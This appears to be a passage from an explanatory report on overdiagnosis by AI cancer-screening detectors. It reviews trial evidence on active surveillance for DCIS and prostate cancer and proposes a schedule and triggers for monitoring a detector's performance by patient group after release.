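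### When treatment can wait

Overdiagnosis does less harm under active surveillance than after immediate surgery, so monitoring lowers *v* in the formula. Suppose immediate surgery gives a *v* of 0.5 and monitoring gives 0.1. If 60% of overdiagnosed older people choose monitoring, the average falls to 0.26, just low enough to favour the lenient setting. But some people with dangerous cancers will also choose monitoring. If the delay in treatment reduces the average benefit of finding those cancers by 10%, the strict setting is narrowly better again. Whether a more sensitive detector is better can therefore depend on how safe monitoring is.

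For DCIS, the main randomised evidence comes from COMET, an American trial that assigned women with low-risk disease to surgery or active monitoring. After two years, 5.9% of the surgery group and 4.2% of the monitoring group had invasive breast cancer (Semba, Childs and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging endocrine sensitivity in ER-positive DCIS*). The surgery group's figure was higher because pathologists examined the removed tissue and found invasive cancers that the biopsy had missed. The monitoring group presumably had about as many hidden cancers, some of which had not yet been found.

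Two years is also too short to judge progression. Thorat (2025) notes in *COMETgazing* that in an earlier trial, the median time to invasive cancer was 4.9 years among women who had no further treatment after surgery. Thorat also suggests that some of the invasive cancers in COMET were overdiagnosed. That is possible, but only longer follow-up can show whether the hidden cancers in the monitoring group stay harmless. Follow-up continues until 2028. About 70% of the monitoring group also took hormone-blocking drugs, so the results may not apply to monitoring alone.

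The Dutch LORD trial tested monitoring without those drugs, and its results reached the public in March 2026. It enrolled 1,423 women, but only the first 73 were randomly assigned, and the rest chose for themselves. After a median of 23 months, the counts were:

| | Surgery (363 women) | Monitoring (1,060 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer found at the first operation | 29 | Does not apply |
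| Invasive cancer found later | 4 | 63 |
| Total | 33 (9%) | 63 (6%) |

EORTC's *Early results from a trial of active surveillance for low-risk DCIS* quotes the lead researcher, Jelle Wesseling, as calling the results "reassuring", and says that recruitment stopped because the protocol required it after 60 invasive cancers. Audio Medica (2026), however, describes the analysis after 60 cancers as a non-binding futility check, which tests whether a trial still has a realistic chance of showing what it set out to show. According to HealthDay's *Active surveillance seems safe for grade 1 to 2 DCIS* (2026), the safety board advised ending recruitment because of the difference between 1% and 6% in cancers found after the first operation.

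Leaving out the 29 cancers is unfair to monitoring, because similar cancers were probably present in that group from the start, but including them can hide a delay in diagnosis. If 8% of the monitored women also had hidden invasive cancer at the start, that would be about 85 women, but doctors have found only 63 so far. The tumours found during monitoring were slightly larger on average (9 millimetres against 6) but no more aggressive. The trial's main result is due at ten years, so it is too early to call monitoring as effective as surgery.

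A Japanese trial, LORETTA, gives more reason for caution. All 340 women took tamoxifen, a hormone-blocking drug, and put off surgery. The researchers had decided in advance to accept monitoring only if the upper end of the interval around the five-year rate of invasive cancer stayed below 7%. Semba and colleagues report that the trial stopped early with an estimated rate of 9.8% (interval 5.2% to 16.1%). The trial had no surgery group for comparison. The risk was higher for women whose DCIS measured two centimetres or more, so a stricter size limit might make monitoring safer. LORIS, a British randomised trial, reached its five-year report in March 2026 (Wallis, van de Wiel and colleagues, 2026, *LORIS*) and is still following its patients.

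The evidence for prostate cancer is much stronger. ProtecT, a British trial, randomly assigned 1,643 men aged 50 to 69 whose cancer had been found by PSA testing. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues published the 15-year results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2023:

| | Monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
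| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |

Deaths from prostate cancer were rare in all three groups, and the differences could easily be due to chance. But the cancer spread about twice as often in the monitoring group, and 61% of those men eventually had surgery or radiotherapy. Some of the men had more than low-risk disease, and the monitoring was less thorough than today's, so men with low-risk cancer might do better now. Almost all the men were white, so the results are less certain for Black men, who are more likely to die of prostate cancer.

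An auditor should therefore find out how many patients in each group choose monitoring. If most well-insured patients choose monitoring and most poorer patients have surgery, the same number of overdiagnoses will do more harm in the poorer group.

### Monitoring after release

Badal and colleagues want developers to decide in advance how often to evaluate a tool and what performance is acceptable. The schedule below is a suggestion based on how long each figure takes to become informative. A programme should record each figure separately for each group.

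| Figure | How often to check | When it starts to be informative |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, recalls and flags that radiologists overrule, per 1,000 screened | Monthly | Within weeks |
| False positives and biopsies, per 1,000 screened | Every three months | Once follow-up tests are complete |
| Low-grade and high-grade cancers, per 1,000 screened | Yearly | After one year, or longer for small groups |
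| Share of patients who have surgery or choose monitoring | Yearly | After one or two years |
| Interval cancers | Yearly | After a full screening interval, often two or three years |
| Advanced cancers in the whole population | Yearly | After about five years |
| Excess diagnoses and deaths, compared with similar people screened without the detector | Every five years | After 10 to 20 years |

A rise in low-grade cancers could give the first hint of extra overdiagnosis within a year, though the second screening round is a better test, as it is in a trial. Confirming the overdiagnosis would take a decade or more, so the programme should record the software version with every result and store enough scans to test old and new versions on the same patients.

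Small groups need wide limits. If a group has about 100 low-grade cancers a year, chance alone can make two years differ by 28. If it has 10, a rise to 18 the next year could be due to chance. Pooling several years of data allows narrower limits but delays the warning.

Automatic alarms also need local testing. Roy and colleagues simulated an alarm that adds up small departures from the expected gap between groups and goes off when the total crosses a limit. How often it raised false alarms or missed changes depended more on the simulated set of patients than on the disease, and a limit tuned on one set failed on others. A hospital could run its own past data through an alarm to count the false alarms.

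The programme should write down what will prompt a change before it starts. These would be sensible triggers:

- A software update or a new type of scanner. Rerun the stored scans before using it on patients, and compare the scores for each group.
- A jump in one group's flags with no matching change in who is being screened. Look for a technical fault first.
- More low-grade cancers in the second round with no fall in interval or advanced cancers. Consider a higher threshold for that group, or monitoring instead of immediate treatment.
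- More interval cancers, or more high-grade cancers that the detector failed to flag. Review the missed scans straight away, and lower the threshold or suspend the detector if it is at fault.

Reporting guidelines cover only part of this. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, has 27 items, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues count 11 where developers should consider underserved groups. Under STARD-AI, published in 2025 for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should address bias and fairness. Under the older STARD checklist that it extends, they should already justify the threshold and report how severe the disease was in people who had it, and an auditor can use both. But accuracy still means agreement with a reference standard, so researchers could follow the checklist in full and count Helen as a success. The checklists also apply only to published studies,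 so a hospital that wants yearly figures on low-grade cancers, treatment and interval cancers by group will need to require them in its contract with the supplier.
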